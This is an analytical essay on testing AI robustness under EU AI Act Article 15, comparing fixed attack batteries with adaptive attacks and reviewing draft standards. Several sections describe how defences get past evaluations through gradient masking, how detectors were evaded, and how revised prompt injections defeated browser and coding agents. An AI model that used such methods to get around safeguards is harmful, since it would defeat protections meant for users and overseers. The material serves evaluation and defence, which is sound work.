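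Each attack runs only on the images that the network still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. Suppose a network classifies nine out of ten photographs correctly before any attack. The first of four attacks makes it misclassify two of the nine, the second makes it misclassify one more, and the other two have no effect. The network still classifies six photographs correctly, so its measured robust accuracy is 60%. If a new, fifth attack makes it misclassify another photograph, the figure falls to 50%. Adding attacks can lower this figure but never raise it, so it is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

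AutoAttack has no settings for the user to tune, so it is fixed in the way a standard needs. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than ten percentage points. This may be the best evidence for fixed tests, because the same procedure, applied to every model, was almost always stricter than the attacks the models' own researchers had chosen.

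In April 2026, the top network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list had 93.68% ordinary accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. An ordinarily trained network, listed for comparison, had 94.78% ordinary accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. A fixed battery can clearly separate a network with a serious defence from one with none. The newest entries date from 2024, though, so progress on this test seems to have slowed.

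The list does not show how much less accurate robust models are than ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary models. Across the four rankings, the robust models' average accuracy on unaltered images was 7.7 to 29.5 points below that of the best ordinary model, and 3.5 to 17.5 points below that of ordinary models of the same or a similar design. A provider could therefore pass an attack battery with a matcher that makes more mistakes with honest travellers. Since Article 15 requires accuracy as well as robustness, the battery would need a pass mark for each.

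AutoAttack also cannot test a border matcher without changes, because its second attack uses a formula that needs at least four possible answers and a matcher has two. A committee would have to adapt the package and then show that the adapted version still finds weaknesses.

### Getting the same score twice

Square Attack and parts of the other attacks involve chance. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack four times on each of four models, with different random numbers each time, and the standard deviation of the scores was below 0.02 percentage points. One run took between 1.6 and 15.1 hours on a single graphics processor, which even a small company can afford. The corruption tests involve no chance once the corrupted images exist.

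Software is a bigger source of disagreement. Croce and colleagues found that changing the version of a programming library shifted a model's ordinary accuracy on ImageNet by up to 0.16 points, so they specified which versions to use. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attacks and found much larger differences. They scored each attack by how close it came to the best combined result of all the attacks. On CIFAR-10, the gradient attack from AutoAttack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another, under the same name. They attribute the gap to details such as the number of restarts.

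Two laboratories could run different implementations of the same attack and reach opposite verdicts. A standard can prevent this by specifying the exact code as well as the name of the attack. This is easy for a fixed battery, because the code only has to be specified once.

A fixed battery can also have published limits. RobustBench excludes three types of model: those whose gradients are zero, those with a random element, and those that solve an optimisation problem for each input. These features can make standard attacks fail without making the model harder to fool. AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks, because this suggests that the gradients were misleading. The rule came from a model whose score fell from 18.50% under AutoAttack to 7.40% when Croce and colleagues gave Square Attack 30 starting points instead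 of one.

A standard could adopt both safeguards. It could declare excluded or flagged systems outside its scope, so that their providers get no presumption of conformity.

The safeguards are imperfect. The second network on the RobustBench list scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first, but 73.10% under an attack adjusted to its design. The network in sixteenth place drops from 71.28% to 64.20%, so it would have met a pass mark of 70% if tested with AutoAttack alone.

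### Noise and faults do not read the standard

These weaknesses matter much less for Article 15(4), which covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, than for Article 15(5), which covers attacks. Engineers can list most ordinary faults in advance, such as a dirty lens, a dropped video frame or a missing date of birth. Publishing the tests also doesn't change which faults occur. Travellers won't walk past the camera differently because a standard includes a test for motion blur, but a person who wants to evade the matcher can read the standard and try an attack it doesn't cover.

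Such lists are possible outside image recognition too. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 15 into questions for providers of hiring software built on language models. The questions include whether the provider has tested the system against external faults and internal ones, such as rapid repeated queries, and whether errors in other companies' software could cause problems. A battery could test for these by submitting the same application 500 times in a minute, or by cutting the connection to the program that reads CVs. Other questions, such as where the provider keeps backup copies, require an inspection.

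One doubt about corruption batteries is whether artificial damage resembles the real kind. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested this with networks that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They measured each network on photographs with the 15 artificial corruptions and on photographs actually taken at night or in rain, snow or fog. Overall, networks that did well on one set tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.759 (1 would be a perfect match). The correlation was 0.867 for snow but only 0.349 for fog, and 0.270 between artificial changes in brightness and real night scenes. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did.

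This supports fixed tests for paragraph 4, provided that the battery uses real photographs where artificial ones are poor substitutes. A set of real night photographs is just as repeatable as a set of computer-darkened ones. The correlations are less useful for setting pass marks, because they show which networks do better than others but not how often any network will fail in real fog.

Fixed test batteries can also become outdated. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) note that newer models train on huge collections of web pictures, which already contain blur, noise and compression. Scores on ImageNet-C are levelling off, and it is unclear whether the models have become better at handling unfamiliar damage or have seen this damage before. Their replacement uses six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding the picture as a mosaic of other pictures.

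This is a serious problem for researchers who want to measure how models handle the unfamiliar, but it seems less serious for a regulator. A matcher that handles blur because it trained on blurred faces still handles blur, and paragraph 4 doesn't specify how a provider has to achieve that. But the old battery no longer shows how a matcher handles disturbances that aren't on the list, so the committee has to keep extending the list.

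### Kidney slides and chest X-rays

In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) raise the more basic objection that robustness depends on what has to stay stable, which disturbances the system will meet, and where people use it, rather than being a fixed property of the system. A single list for all high-risk systems would then be either too vague to apply or wrong for many of them.

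They illustrate this with two studies that look very similar. Both use the same broad type of neural network to detect disease in medical images. The first looks for kidney cancer in tissue slides. Its researchers trained the network on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection, and tested it on slides from the University of Aachen. They then ran six kinds of attack, including AutoAttack, at three strengths each. The second study looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Its researchers trained the network on X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, and ran no attacks. They tested it on other X-rays from the same hospital and on a set from the United States, to see whether it still worked on a different population.

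Both studies measured AUROC before and after the disturbance. AUROC is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen image with the disease higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Although the measure was the same, neither test could replace the other. For example, attacking the X-ray network would not show whether it works on American patients.

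The natural reply is to write a battery for each sector. Both studies used fixed tests, with named datasets, a set procedure and a common measure, and another laboratory could repeat either one. The right battery depends on context, but a committee can study the context and then fix the battery. The studies also differ partly because the researchers chose to investigate different things. If both networks were high-risk products, both would have to meet paragraphs 4 and 5, and a battery for medical imaging could include a test on a second hospital's images as well as a set of attacks.

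Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards that set common principles, and standards for each domain that list the relevant disturbances. Providers could suggest new methods through a shared repository that the standards organisations would maintain. They read the Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC as allowing this approach, since it says standards should cover particular domains where relevant. The JRC brief instead favours requirements that apply across sectors, with specific ones added when necessary.

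A practical weakness of the reply is the amount of work it would require. Annex III alone would need many batteries, and JTC 21 is already late with a much shorter list of general standards. Tamponi and colleagues also warn that benchmarks can become obsolete within months. It would make sense to start with uses that already have usable benchmarks, like face matching and medical imaging. A sector battery for systems that allocate housing may not be ready for a long time.

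### What a fail and a pass each show

A failed attack test is strong evidence of a weakness. If the battery alters a photograph within the limit and the matcher misses the match, the weakness exists, and anyone can confirm it by running the altered photograph again. If the measured robust accuracy is 60%, the true figure for those photographs is 60% or lower. A failed corruption test shows that the system falls short of the pass mark under the listed conditions.

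A failed test does not show that the weakness matters in practice. Croce and colleagues note that small pixel changes are a realistic threat where an attacker can submit an image digitally, but physical attacks usually look quite different. A visa applicant could upload an altered file, for example, while a traveller could wear odd glasses in front of the camera. A face matcher could fail the pixel test but resist the glasses, or pass the test but be fooled by the glasses.

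For natural disturbances, a pass shows only that the system met the standard on these photographs, with this kind and amount of damage. If the photographs resemble those at the border, we can reasonably expect similar results there, within limits that depend partly on how many photographs the battery contains. For attacks, a pass shows only that these attacks, with these settings and this limit, made the system fail on no more photographs than the standard allows, and an attacker can use other attacks. Croce and colleagues say that a good result on RobustBench "does not guarantee the safety" of a model in use, and Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as the minimal test for a new defence.

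## The case for testing by adaptive attack

Many researchers who study attacks on machine learning think a fixed battery is the wrong kind of evidence about security, however well its items are chosen. They think a tester has to study the particular system and then try to break it, an approach called an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines this as an attack constructed after the defence has been completely specified, in which the attacker uses knowledge of the defence and is limited only by the threat model.

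The committee chooses the attacks in a fixed battery before the provider builds a matcher that withstands them, whereas an adaptive attacker responds to the finished matcher, as the visa applicant did with his photograph.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a guide for researchers, recommends assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. This rule comes from cryptography, where Auguste Kerckhoffs stated it in 1883. A defender may keep something secret only if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by using the system. An encryption key meets both conditions, but the design of a face matcher sold to twenty border agencies fails the first, because the provider can't easily replace it once it leaks.

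The guide also explains why random testing is no substitute for an attack. Suppose a system fails on one input in a billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, so the system will almost certainly appear never to fail. An attacker searches for failures deliberately and may find one quickly.

### A figure that can only fall

Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because a defence works only if no attack can get past it. Any list of attacks is finite, so testing can show that a defence fails but can't show that it works.

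This is why a measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound. Let A be the set of attacks in a battery, r(A) the robust accuracy measured with them, and ρ the true robust accuracy. If somebody adds a new attack a within the same threat model, then:

ρ ≤ r(A ∪ {a}) ≤ r(A)

A pass mark sets a minimum for robust accuracy, but a score on a fixed battery gives only an upper limit. Suppose a standard requires a robust accuracy of at least 60%, and a matcher scores 74% on the battery. A year later, a new attack reduces its accuracy to 41%. The matcher has not changed, so its true robust accuracy was already 41% or lower when it passed. A committee could avoid this contradiction by defining the pass mark as a score on the listed attacks. The matcher would then have passed fairly, but its score would not show how well it withstands other attacks.

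Showing that the true figure is at least 60% requires a proof. For some networks, researchers can prove that no change below a certain size alters the answer for a given photograph. Carlini and colleagues prefer such proofs where they are available, but point out that each one covers only specific test images, not the next traveller's photograph. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) adds that one common method requires a lot of computation and usually guarantees protection against only the smallest of the changes that people fail to notice.

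An adaptive attack also gives only an upper bound on robustness, which a cleverer attacker might lower, but the bound should be closer to the truth than a fixed battery's. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) explain why in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, with an informal rule that somebody can design a weak defence to stop whatever attack a tester picks. A system can therefore withstand every attack on a list and still be easy to fool. Three studies between 2017 and 2020 showed that this had happened many times, usually without the designers realising it.

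### Ten detectors

By 2017, researchers had tried many ways to make networks classify altered images correctly, and most of these methods had failed. Some researchers turned to detecting the altered images instead. At the border, such a detector would screen visa photographs on upload and reject suspicious ones.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods, drawn from seven recent papers, on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They considered an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, one who knows how its designers trained it but has no access to it, and one who knows everything about it.

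Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers believed when Carlini and Wagner used a stronger general attack, even though the attacker was unaware of the detectors. One detector caught 99% of the images altered by simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of the genuine images. When Carlini and Wagner tailored their attacks to each detector, they got past all ten. Some detectors forced them to make larger changes, but on CIFAR-10 the altered images still looked the same as the originals.

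One method had worked on the MNIST digits only because the images have blank borders. The usual attacks left faint marks there, which the method detected. On CIFAR-10, where the borders aren't blank, the difference between attacked and clean images disappeared. A fixed battery built from those digits and those attacks would have approved the method even though it depended on blank borders.

### Gradient masking

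A year later, Athalye and colleagues found a more general reason why weak defences pass tests. Most strong attacks on images follow the gradient, as the first two attacks in AutoAttack do. If a defence makes the gradient useless, these attacks stop making progress, even though the network may still give wrong answers to slightly altered images. Researchers call this gradient masking.

For example, thermometer encoding, one of the defences they studied, replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A brightness of 0.67 gives the same row, so a tiny change to the pixel has no effect on the network and the gradient is zero. A somewhat larger change alters the row and can still lead to a wrong answer.

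Randomness can also mask gradients, because the gradient then differs each time the attacker calculates it. A very long chain of calculations can mask them too, by making the gradient shrink to almost zero or grow extremely large. Designers don't always mask gradients on purpose. A provider might add a rounding step to save memory and, as a side effect, get a better score on an attack battery.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers argued that their methods held up against an attacker with full access to the network, and none offered a proof. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. Keeping to the threat model in each paper, the researchers completely defeated six of the seven and partly defeated the other. The results for four of them were:

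| Defence | Test images | Robust accuracy in the original paper | Robust accuracy found by Athalye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Cropping, compressing or partly rebuilding the image | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Replacing the image with a more typical one close to it | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

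Going by the compression result, shrinking or compressing uploads at the visa office may protect the border matcher from an attacker who doesn't know about that step, but it protects the matcher much less from one who does.

Athalye and colleagues could not lower the figures for the other two defences. Both used adversarial training, which means training the network on altered images until it classifies them correctly. The inventors of thermometer encoding had also combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy, which Athalye and colleagues reduced to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept 47%, so adding the encoding had made the network easier to fool, although it looked far more robust.

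Gradient masking often leaves signs. For example, an attack that doesn't use the gradient may do better than one that does, or allowing larger changes may not help the attacker. With no limit on the changes, an attacker could turn any photograph into a grey square, so an attack that still fails must be faulty. A fixed battery can include checks for such signs, and AutoAttack has one such check. But Athalye and colleagues warn that the signs may not reveal every case of gradient masking.

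The problem has since come up in privacy research. Some defences aim to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's training data, which for a face matcher would mean people's faces. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that designers of these defences had changed the gradients the attacks depend on but kept testing with fixed attacks. Simple adaptations of the attacks recovered substantially more of the data. Article 15(5) covers attacks on confidentiality as well as adversarial examples, so a fixed battery for testing confidentiality could fail in the same way.

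### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

Designers responded to these findings by testing new defences adaptively. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no new defences came with an adaptive test in 2017, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. To check whether the newer defences were robust, Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen from three leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea. Their attacks got past all thirteen and reduced accuracy substantially below what the original papers had claimed.

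Tramèr and colleagues had expected one of these defences to hold. It used a separate detector for each class of image, and its designers "seemed to have done everything right". But the designers had tested it by trying to fool the detectors for all the wrong classes at once, when an attacker needs to fool only one. After Tramèr and colleagues corrected the attack, the robust accuracy of one version of the defence fell from 30% to 11%, and that of another from 55% to 37%.

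AutoAttack's developers had run it on four of the defences in the study. It only partly succeeded on two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely, and it can't be applied directly to defences that detect altered images and reject them. Four defences is a small sample, but the result fits the RobustBench entries that lost several points when researchers adjusted an attack to each entry's design.

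These studies are limited as evidence about products. The defences were research prototypes, mostly tested on small pictures, and Tramèr and colleagues chose theirs to illustrate ideas, so the results can't show what share of commercial face matchers would fail. All three studies also share a co-author, Nicholas Carlini. But Tramèr and colleagues sent their results to the designers of all thirteen defences. The designers of twelve accepted that the attacks worked, and those of the other didn't reply. Adversarial training has also held up, although *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that it reduces ordinary accuracy, becomes harder with larger models and doesn't extend from one threat model to another.

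The people who made these mistakes were specialists who published their methods for others to check, and by 2020 they knew the history. A provider that assesses its own system under the AI Act's internal control procedure may have less expertise and has more to lose from a bad result.

### Why language models are harder

In the work on images discussed so far, a small change either causes a wrong answer or it doesn't, and the threat model can limit the shift in each colour value to 8/255. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that robustness is harder to define, achieve and measure for language models.

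Hiring software that reads CVs and ranks applicants is a high-risk use where this matters. An applicant can write anything in a CV, so there is no natural limit on how much an attacker can change the input. A CV also consists of words, which an attacker can't adjust by tiny amounts, so gradients are much less useful. Rando and colleagues report that people still did better than automated methods at finding the worst inputs. If the software writes assessments in free text, testers also have to judge whether an attack has succeeded. Researchers often leave this to another language model, which makes mistakes and may itself be open to attack. The company that supplies the underlying model may also update it without saying so, in which case the test results describe a version that is no longer in use.

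Some of these difficulties are smaller for high-risk systems than for general chatbots. If text hidden in a CV moves an applicant from 80th place to first, the attack has clearly succeeded. Rando and colleagues accept that prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that a language model reads, often have a clear goal. The unlimited choice of inputs is still a problem, however.

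They also accept that newer models may withstand the average attack better, but they see little improvement against the worst attacks and doubt that current evaluations are good enough to track progress. A fixed list of known attacks is better suited to measuring resistance to the average attack than to the worst ones.

Later results support their doubts about evaluation. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past twelve published defences for language models. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although the original evaluations had found success rates near zero for the majority.

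### Results from 2026

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on browser agents, AI systems that read web pages and act for a user. They collected more than 32,000 prompt injections that people had planted on real websites. When they replayed injections unchanged, only a few per cent succeeded. They then had a program revise each failed injection based on the agent's response, until it worked or the attempts ran out. The revised attacks succeeded 78.79% of the time on average, and 95.41% of the time against the most vulnerable agent. Replaying even a large set of real attacks therefore greatly understated how often an attacker could succeed by revising the ones that failed.

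An attacker's success rate depends heavily on the number of attempts allowed. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, cite figures that Anthropic published for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, working as a coding agent. An adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. *AutoPI* (2026) therefore reports attack success as a function of the number of attempts. A standard that set a maximum success rate of 5% without fixing the number of attempts would mean very little. For hiring software, the right number might be low if each person can apply only once, but much higher if applicants can practise on the same product elsewhere.

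Some defences hold up against adaptive attacks. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each action an agent wants to take against rules enforced outside the language model. Progent cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack did no better, at 2.6%. This is encouraging, because nothing an attacker writes to the model can create an exception to a fixed rule. But the researchers used one small model and one handwritten type of attack, and say their result does not establish that such defences are harder to beat.

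### How realistic the attacker is

Adaptive testing often assumes an attacker with a copy of the system and plenty of computing power, and critics doubt that such attackers exist. Much of this criticism comes from work on network intrusion detectors, which look for hostile traffic. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that a real intruder has no access to the detector's gradients, and cites earlier research that found no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade one. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) repeats a slogan from the same debate, "Real attackers don't compute gradients."

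This doubt is reasonable for many high-risk uses. Annex III includes software that ranks emergency calls by urgency, and few callers would have both the motive and the means to alter the sound of their voice to fool it. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues make a similar point about the often-discussed attack on road signs, noting that hardly anyone gains financially from harming self-driving cars.

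But an attacker can manage without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that a real attacker could run much the same search by trying random variations and keeping whichever works best. An attacker doesn't always need access to the system either. Carlini and Wagner trained their own copy of one digit detector on separate data, designed altered images to fool the copy, and found that 98% of them also fooled the original. Someone trying to evade a border matcher could try the same with a similar network. The lack of recorded cases at borders is also weak evidence against such attacks, because nobody records a missed match.

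An adaptive attack doesn't have to assume an all-powerful attacker. The tester works within a threat model, which can limit the attacker to a single photograph, with no copy of the matcher and no chance to practise. Article 15 requires measures against adversarial examples only "where appropriate", so a provider of emergency-call software might justify a very light test. The criticism is a good reason to choose the threat model carefully for each use, but it doesn't show that a fixed list of tests would reveal what a realistic attacker can do.

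### What attack tests cost

A fixed battery takes little work to rerun, while an adaptive attack needs skilled people who must first understand the system. When Athalye and colleagues re-evaluated the 2018 defences, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. A provider already has its own code, so it would avoid most of that work, but it would still need skilled people. Nasr and colleagues describe large-scale testing by people as expensive.

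Computing can be expensive too. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) ran fixed attacks on 420 cases but adaptive ones on only 40, because running them all would have cost too much. Several defences that did well against the fixed attacks failed in up to half of the 40 cases. This saving makes the results harder to interpret, because the 40 cases came from a "vulnerable subset" and the failure rate across all 420 may be lower.

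Adaptive attacks are becoming easier to automate. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that they "cannot be automated". In March 2025, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues) reported that language models working alone could break between 13% and 21% of a set of real published defences, depending on the model. A year later, *Claudini* (2026) reported that AI agents had devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, and proposed such automated research as the minimum standard for evaluating defences. A small provider may soon be able to afford a reasonable adaptive test, if it can't already. Attackers can use the same tools, which would make any fixed list of attacks go out of date faster.

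### When the attack fails

Weak testers are a more serious problem than cost. If an adaptive attack fails, the system may be robust, or the tester may have done a poor job. A provider that hires a bad tester gets a better result, which can't happen when every provider has to run the same battery correctly.

Even good testers can fail at first. One of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner studied added randomness to the network, and it still caught 60% of the altered images from their first tailored attack. They worked out why, changed the attack and fooled the detector 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported a fairly successful defence.

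Simple programming errors have the same effect. For one of the thirteen later defences, the designers tried two standard attacks that normally give similar results, but one succeeded 8.5% of the time and the other over 32%. Tramèr and colleagues found that the designers' code left out a standard step. Their own attack reduced the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%.

Some researchers now decline to treat failed attacks as evidence that a defence is robust. *RAISED* (2026) reports that its defence withstood most runs of an adaptive attack program, but says that a failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness". *AutoDojo* (2026), an automated adaptive test, sometimes finds fewer successful attacks than a fixed test, and the paper warns that an attacker with more resources might do better than both.

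A regulator can partly deal with this by checking the testers' competence. The 2019 guide recommends trying an attack on defences already known to be broken, or on deliberately weakened models. A team that can't break those shouldn't be certifying a border matcher. The guide also suggests doubling the length of the search to see whether more attacks succeed, and checking that the adaptive attack does better than the standard ones. But Carlini and colleagues insist that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that following it blindly would probably do harm, so somebody still has to judge whether the tester tried hard enough.

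A standard could also require both kinds of test, and count a photograph as correct only if the matcher gets it right under both the fixed and the adaptive attacks. A provider that hired a weak tester could then score no higher than it would on the battery alone.

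## The case for regulating how tests are chosen

A standard that lists tests has to be kept up to date, and one that relies on attackers has to specify how skilled they must be. A middle position leaves both jobs to the provider but regulates how it does them. The standard would specify how to work out who might attack the system, how to select tests that match those attackers, when to set the pass marks and which reasons to write down, but it would not name the tests.

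Supporters can point to Article 15(5), which requires technical solutions to be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. A single list of tests would be too weak for a system that matches identities at a border or needlessly heavy for emergency-call ranking software, which few people have reason to fool. A provider can also add a new attack to its tests within days, while a committee may need more than a year to revise a standard.

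The Commission's 2023 request for standards partly supports this approach. Tamponi and colleagues point out that, under the request, standards that can't cover every intended purpose should offer a range of technical options and guidance on applying them. Providers would then choose according to their system's purpose. But the request also calls for concrete, verifiable specifications, including testing procedures, so a standard that only required providers to choose sensibly would not satisfy it.

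### From circumstances to tests

CEN-CENELEC's JTC 21 appears to have taken the middle position on cybersecurity. Its draft standard for Article 15(5), prEN 18282, went to public enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date. National bodies had 12 weeks to vote, according to the Serbian standards institute, ISS (2026). The planned publication date is 12 January 2027. If the draft takes as long as EN 18286 did to go from enquiry to legal effect, providers could rely on it from late April 2027, about seven months before the rules apply to the border matcher.

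The main clauses put the provider's work in a fixed order. The border examples here are illustrations and do not come from the draft:

1. Circumstances (clause 6): applicants upload their own photographs, and officers review only the matches that the system reports.
2. Vulnerabilities (clause 7): the network may give a slightly altered photograph a very different template.
3. Threats (clause 8): an applicant who expects the police to stop him practises on a similar network at home.
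4. Risks (clause 9): the provider considers how likely this is and how much harm a missed match could do.
5. Measures (clause 10): the provider trains the network on altered photographs, or the visa office takes the photograph itself.
6. Testing (clause 11): the provider checks whether the measures work.

Clause 12 covers the documentation of these steps. Clause 10 is the most detailed. It covers five kinds of weakness or attack, from data poisoning to model flaws, and under each it has separate headings for the five tasks listed in Article 15(5): preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling for attacks. A further heading covers threats to generative AI.

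Listing the threats before choosing the tests connects each test to a threat. If a provider writes that applicants may practise fooling a similar network, but then tests only blurred photographs, anyone who reads the file can see that the tests don't cover that threat. With a fixed battery, a provider can run every test correctly without considering who might want to fool its matcher.

The draft's results feed into the provider's overall risk management, and the draft does not set up a risk management system of its own. JTC 21 is writing a separate standard for overall risk management, prEN 18228. CEN's *AI Risk Management* describes a process for identifying, evaluating and controlling risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

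prEN 18282 may not fully match the Act's meaning of risk. It repeats the Act's definition, but it also defines "cybersecurity risk for AI systems" as potential loss or disruption from an incident, and a note to that definition mentions harm to an organisation. When the matcher misses a wanted man, most of the harm falls on people outside the organisation. A provider that considered only its own losses might decide that this threat deserved little testing. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 partly because of a similar difference in the meaning of risk. The draft's introduction does mention harm to safety, health and fundamental rights, so the note may only be loosely worded.

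### What the testing clause covers

CEN and CENELEC sell the full draft. The free sample ends in the definitions, so clause 11 is public only as a list of headings. These include "Life cycle triggers", "Types of cybersecurity testing", "Composite and red-team testing" and "Acceptance criteria". Red-team testing generally means that people play the attacker. The headings under "Adversarial testing" cover identifying relevant attacks, designing and running tests, and "Attacker knowledge assumptions". Poisoning, confidentiality and the exploitation of models or algorithms have their own headings.

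These headings list subjects without stating the rules. The passage on attacker knowledge might require testers to assume that the attacker knows everything about the system, as Carlini and colleagues advise, or let providers make any assumption they can justify. "Acceptance criteria" might set numbers or only require that some be chosen.

Other parts of the sample make a full test battery unlikely. Clause 11 runs from page 36 to page 39, and about one of those pages covers adversarial testing. A page has room for a short list of attacks, but not for test images, settings and pass marks for every use in Annex III. The draft has no normative references (other documents that users must also follow), so it does not bring in a battery that way. Its only binding annex is about AI-specific assets.

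The introduction also sets out principles for reading the draft. Under Principle 4, the draft "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks" and aims for proportionate, evidence-based mitigation. This is realistic, but a successful attack on the matcher would therefore not by itself show that the provider had departed from the standard.

Principle 3 lets providers use alternative measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if they justify them in the technical documentation. The draft defines a measure as an action that addresses identified risks or ensures compliance, which may be broad enough to include a test. A firm of ten people could then argue that it can't afford an adaptive attack and run a published attack package instead. The draft's scope statement mentions "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution achieves its goal, but these will have little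 effect if providers can easily justify an alternative.

### A robustness standard that started again

Work on Article 15(4), which covers errors and faults, is less advanced. JTC 21 had planned to cover it in prEN 18229-2, the accuracy and robustness part of a larger framework on trustworthy AI. The scope given in ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025) describes high-level requirements for AI systems in general and a method for adapting them to particular stakeholders, domains or applications. This also sounds more like a guide to choosing tests than a list of them, though a scope statement is weak evidence.

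A pre-enquiry comment period on prEN 18229-2 closed on 6 January 2026, and the Serbian catalogue shows no enquiry vote. JTC 21 then divided up the subject. Part 2 is now about transparency, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from StandICT.eu, a project that supports European standards experts. The entry from DIN, the German standards body, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), still has "Accuracy and robustness" in its title, although its abstract is about transparency. It lists a draft for January 2027.

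Robustness is now covered by Part 5 of the standard, prEN 18229-5. DIN lists 4 August 2026 as the start date for both this part and Part 4, on accuracy, and lists no draft of either. A non-binding guide to robustness from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, singles out prEN 18229-2 as a technical reference to watch, so providers who follow that advice may end up with a document about transparency rather than robustness.

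At the pace of EN 18286, the project's standard would have to enter its enquiry by mid-December 2026 to have legal effect in time for the border matcher. The project is four months old and has no draft on the German list, so it is unlikely to meet that date. The matcher's provider may therefore have a standard for deliberate attacks before it has one for ordinary faults such as dirty lenses and dim light, even though ordinary faults are easier to list and test.

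### Setting a threshold under ISO/IEC 24029

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), which comes from outside the EU process, is a more complete public example of the approach. It is a draft of the third part of an international series, ISO/IEC 24029. Part 1, a technical report that CEN and CENELEC adopted in December 2023, gives background on existing methods. Tamponi and colleagues explain that it distinguishes statistical, formal and empirical methods, the last of which rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement. Part 2, published in 2023, covers the choice and use of formal methods, which can prove robustness properties mathematically.

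Part 3 covers statistical methods, meaning tests on samples of data. At the start of a project, the organisation has to specify which disturbances the system should withstand, given where people will use it. For a camera, it might start with the conditions at the site and divide them into categories such as weather and lighting. Later, it can add disturbances it has found in real data.

The organisation then decides how to measure robustness. Two of the options are simple calculations:

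performance drop = performance in expected conditions − performance under the disturbance

failure rate = number of tests failed ÷ number of tests run

A system counts as robust to a particular kind of input change if its failure rate under that change is below a threshold. For example, a provider of hiring software could swap neighbouring letters in 1,000 CVs to imitate typing errors. If the software's assessment changes for 30 of them, the failure rate is 3%, so the software passes if the threshold is 5%.

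The organisation, not Part 3, sets the 5% threshold. It must do so before the assessment, based on the task, the context, existing knowledge and good practice, and must justify the threshold in the documentation. One kind of metric estimates the smallest change that would alter a network's decision. The draft advises using this metric's results to compare models, not as an absolute measure of robustness.

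Several other rules limit the provider's freedom. The provider has to test disturbances separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations, such as dim light with motion blur. If it divides the test data into groups, it must justify the division so that the grouping doesn't skew the result. The test data should be independent of the training data as far as practical. If the provider later moves the network to hardware that calculates less precisely, it should check that the system still meets the thresholds.

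The rule on timing has a gap, however. An organisation that sets no threshold at the start can set one during development, after measuring the system's baseline performance. By then, a provider may have tried its matcher in dim light and seen accuracy fall by 12 percentage points. It could then set the maximum allowed drop at 15 points, write a plausible justification, and pass the formal assessment.

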